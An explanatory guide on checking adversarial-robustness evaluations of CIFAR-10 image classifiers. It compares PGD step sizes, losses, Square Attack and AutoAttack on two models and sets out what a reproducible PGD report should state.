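Croce and Hein's 2020 results show when an evaluator should have become suspicious of a model. The table covers two CIFAR-10 models, both attacked with a budget of 8/255. One is a ResNet-50 that Engstrom and others released in 2019 with the Robustness software library. The other is the less robust of two bilaterally trained networks by Wang and Zhang, also from 2019. Each PGD result comes from 100 steps and five starts.

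| Stage | Engstrom | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.03% | 92.82% |
| Originally reported under attack | 53.29% | 66.9% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, ε/10 | 52.06% | 69.63% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, ε/4 | 51.90% | 69.10% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 2ε | 53.30% | 61.03% |
| PGD, ratio loss, ε/4 | 53.04% | 49.01% |
| PGD, ratio loss, 2ε | 54.41% | 35.15% |
| Square Attack | 58.12% | 66.77% |
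| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 26.93% |

The Wang and Zhang model's accuracy under PGD with steps of ε/4 is already a weak warning sign, because it is 2.2 points higher than in the original report. The original attack probably found adversarial examples that this one missed, but a different selection of test images could also explain a gap of that size.

The step-size sweep should have been enough to reveal the problem with the Wang and Zhang model. Raising the step size to 2ε lowered that model's accuracy by 8 points, whereas it raised the Engstrom model's accuracy by 1.4 points, as expected when gradients are useful. A sweep limited to ε/10 and ε/4 would have shown a difference of only half a point, which would have been falsely reassuring.

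Changing the loss confirmed the problem. With steps of 2ε, the ratio loss lowered the Wang and Zhang model's accuracy by another 26 points, while on the Engstrom model it was slightly weaker than cross-entropy. Square Attack also beat PGD with steps of ε/4 on the Wang and Zhang model, so that PGD run clearly failed the gradient-free check. But Square Attack did worse than PGD with steps of 2ε, so an evaluator who compared only its average result with that of the best PGD run would have seen nothing wrong.

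Accuracy under the ratio loss at 2ε was still 8 points above AutoAttack's result. After a check fails, the evaluator should keep adding different attacks until several in a row find almost no new adversarial examples.

The Engstrom model passed every check, yet the lowest robust accuracy PGD found was still 2.65 points too high. Targeted Auto-PGD with the ratio loss found nearly all of the errors PGD had missed, lowering robust accuracy to 49.32%. Passing every check is therefore no reason to skip the later attacks. In this case, stopping after PGD with step size ε/4 would also have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

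### What a report must state

Someone who wants to repeat a PGD evaluation needs the following details:

- **Model and data:** the exact weights, the preprocessing, the number of test images and how the evaluator chose them, and the clean accuracy.
- **Threat model:** the norm, ε with its scale, the valid range, the point in the pipeline where the budget applies, and what the attacker knows.
- **Attack:** the loss, step size, step count, number and type of starts, targets, and whether the code returns the best or the last iterate.
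- **Software and cost:** the library and its version, the numerical precision, and the number of forward and backward passes per image.
- **Randomness:** the seeds and, for models that make random choices, the number of gradients averaged per step and the rule for counting a success.
- **Results:** the accuracy after each attack, the accuracy after combining them image by image, and the outcome of each check, including any that failed.

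Cinà and colleagues found large differences between versions of the same attack, so the choice of library matters. The number of test images also matters. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1 percentage point with 10,000.

A complete statement might read: "Robust accuracy is at most 51.90% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. We measured this using PGD with cross-entropy loss, 100 steps of size 2/255 and five random starts."

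Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code, the trained model they tested, and a one-line command that runs the complete defence. In one re-examination of published defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Releasing the altered images also lets anyone confirm the successes without repeating the attack. For the results table, Carlini and colleagues prefer a few different, carefully tuned attacks to a long list of similar ones.

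### Reading a paper that gives only "PGD-20"

"PGD-20" normally means PGD with 20 steps. The name doesn't specify the step size, the budget, the loss, the number of starts or the iterate returned. With a budget ε of 8/255, 20 steps of 2/255 cover a total distance of 5ε, while 20 steps of 0.4/255 cover only ε, which is too little. Both are PGD-20, so readers should look for the settings in the appendix or code before comparing two PGD-20 results.

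If the settings are reasonable and the model uses ordinary adversarial training, the reported robustness is probably a few points too high. If the defence adds randomness, a component without a useful derivative, an unusual loss or a new way of generating training images, the error could be tens of points. Wang and Zhang's model belongs to the last group, and even five runs of 100 steps overstated its robustness by 42 points. Readers should also check whether the model was trained on the same attack used to test it.

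Readers can sometimes apply the checks without running any code, using other results in the paper. They have reason to distrust the headline figure if a table shows higher accuracy under PGD-20 than under FGSM, or if a plot shows accuracy levelling off well above zero as the perturbation budget grows. Readers can also check whether comparisons with earlier defences use the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured or the figure from the original paper.

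If the weights are public, running AutoAttack will resolve many of these doubts. Otherwise, unless the paper shows that the attack worked properly, a reported 55% accuracy under PGD-20 means only that robust accuracy is at most 55%, assuming the attack stayed within its budget.
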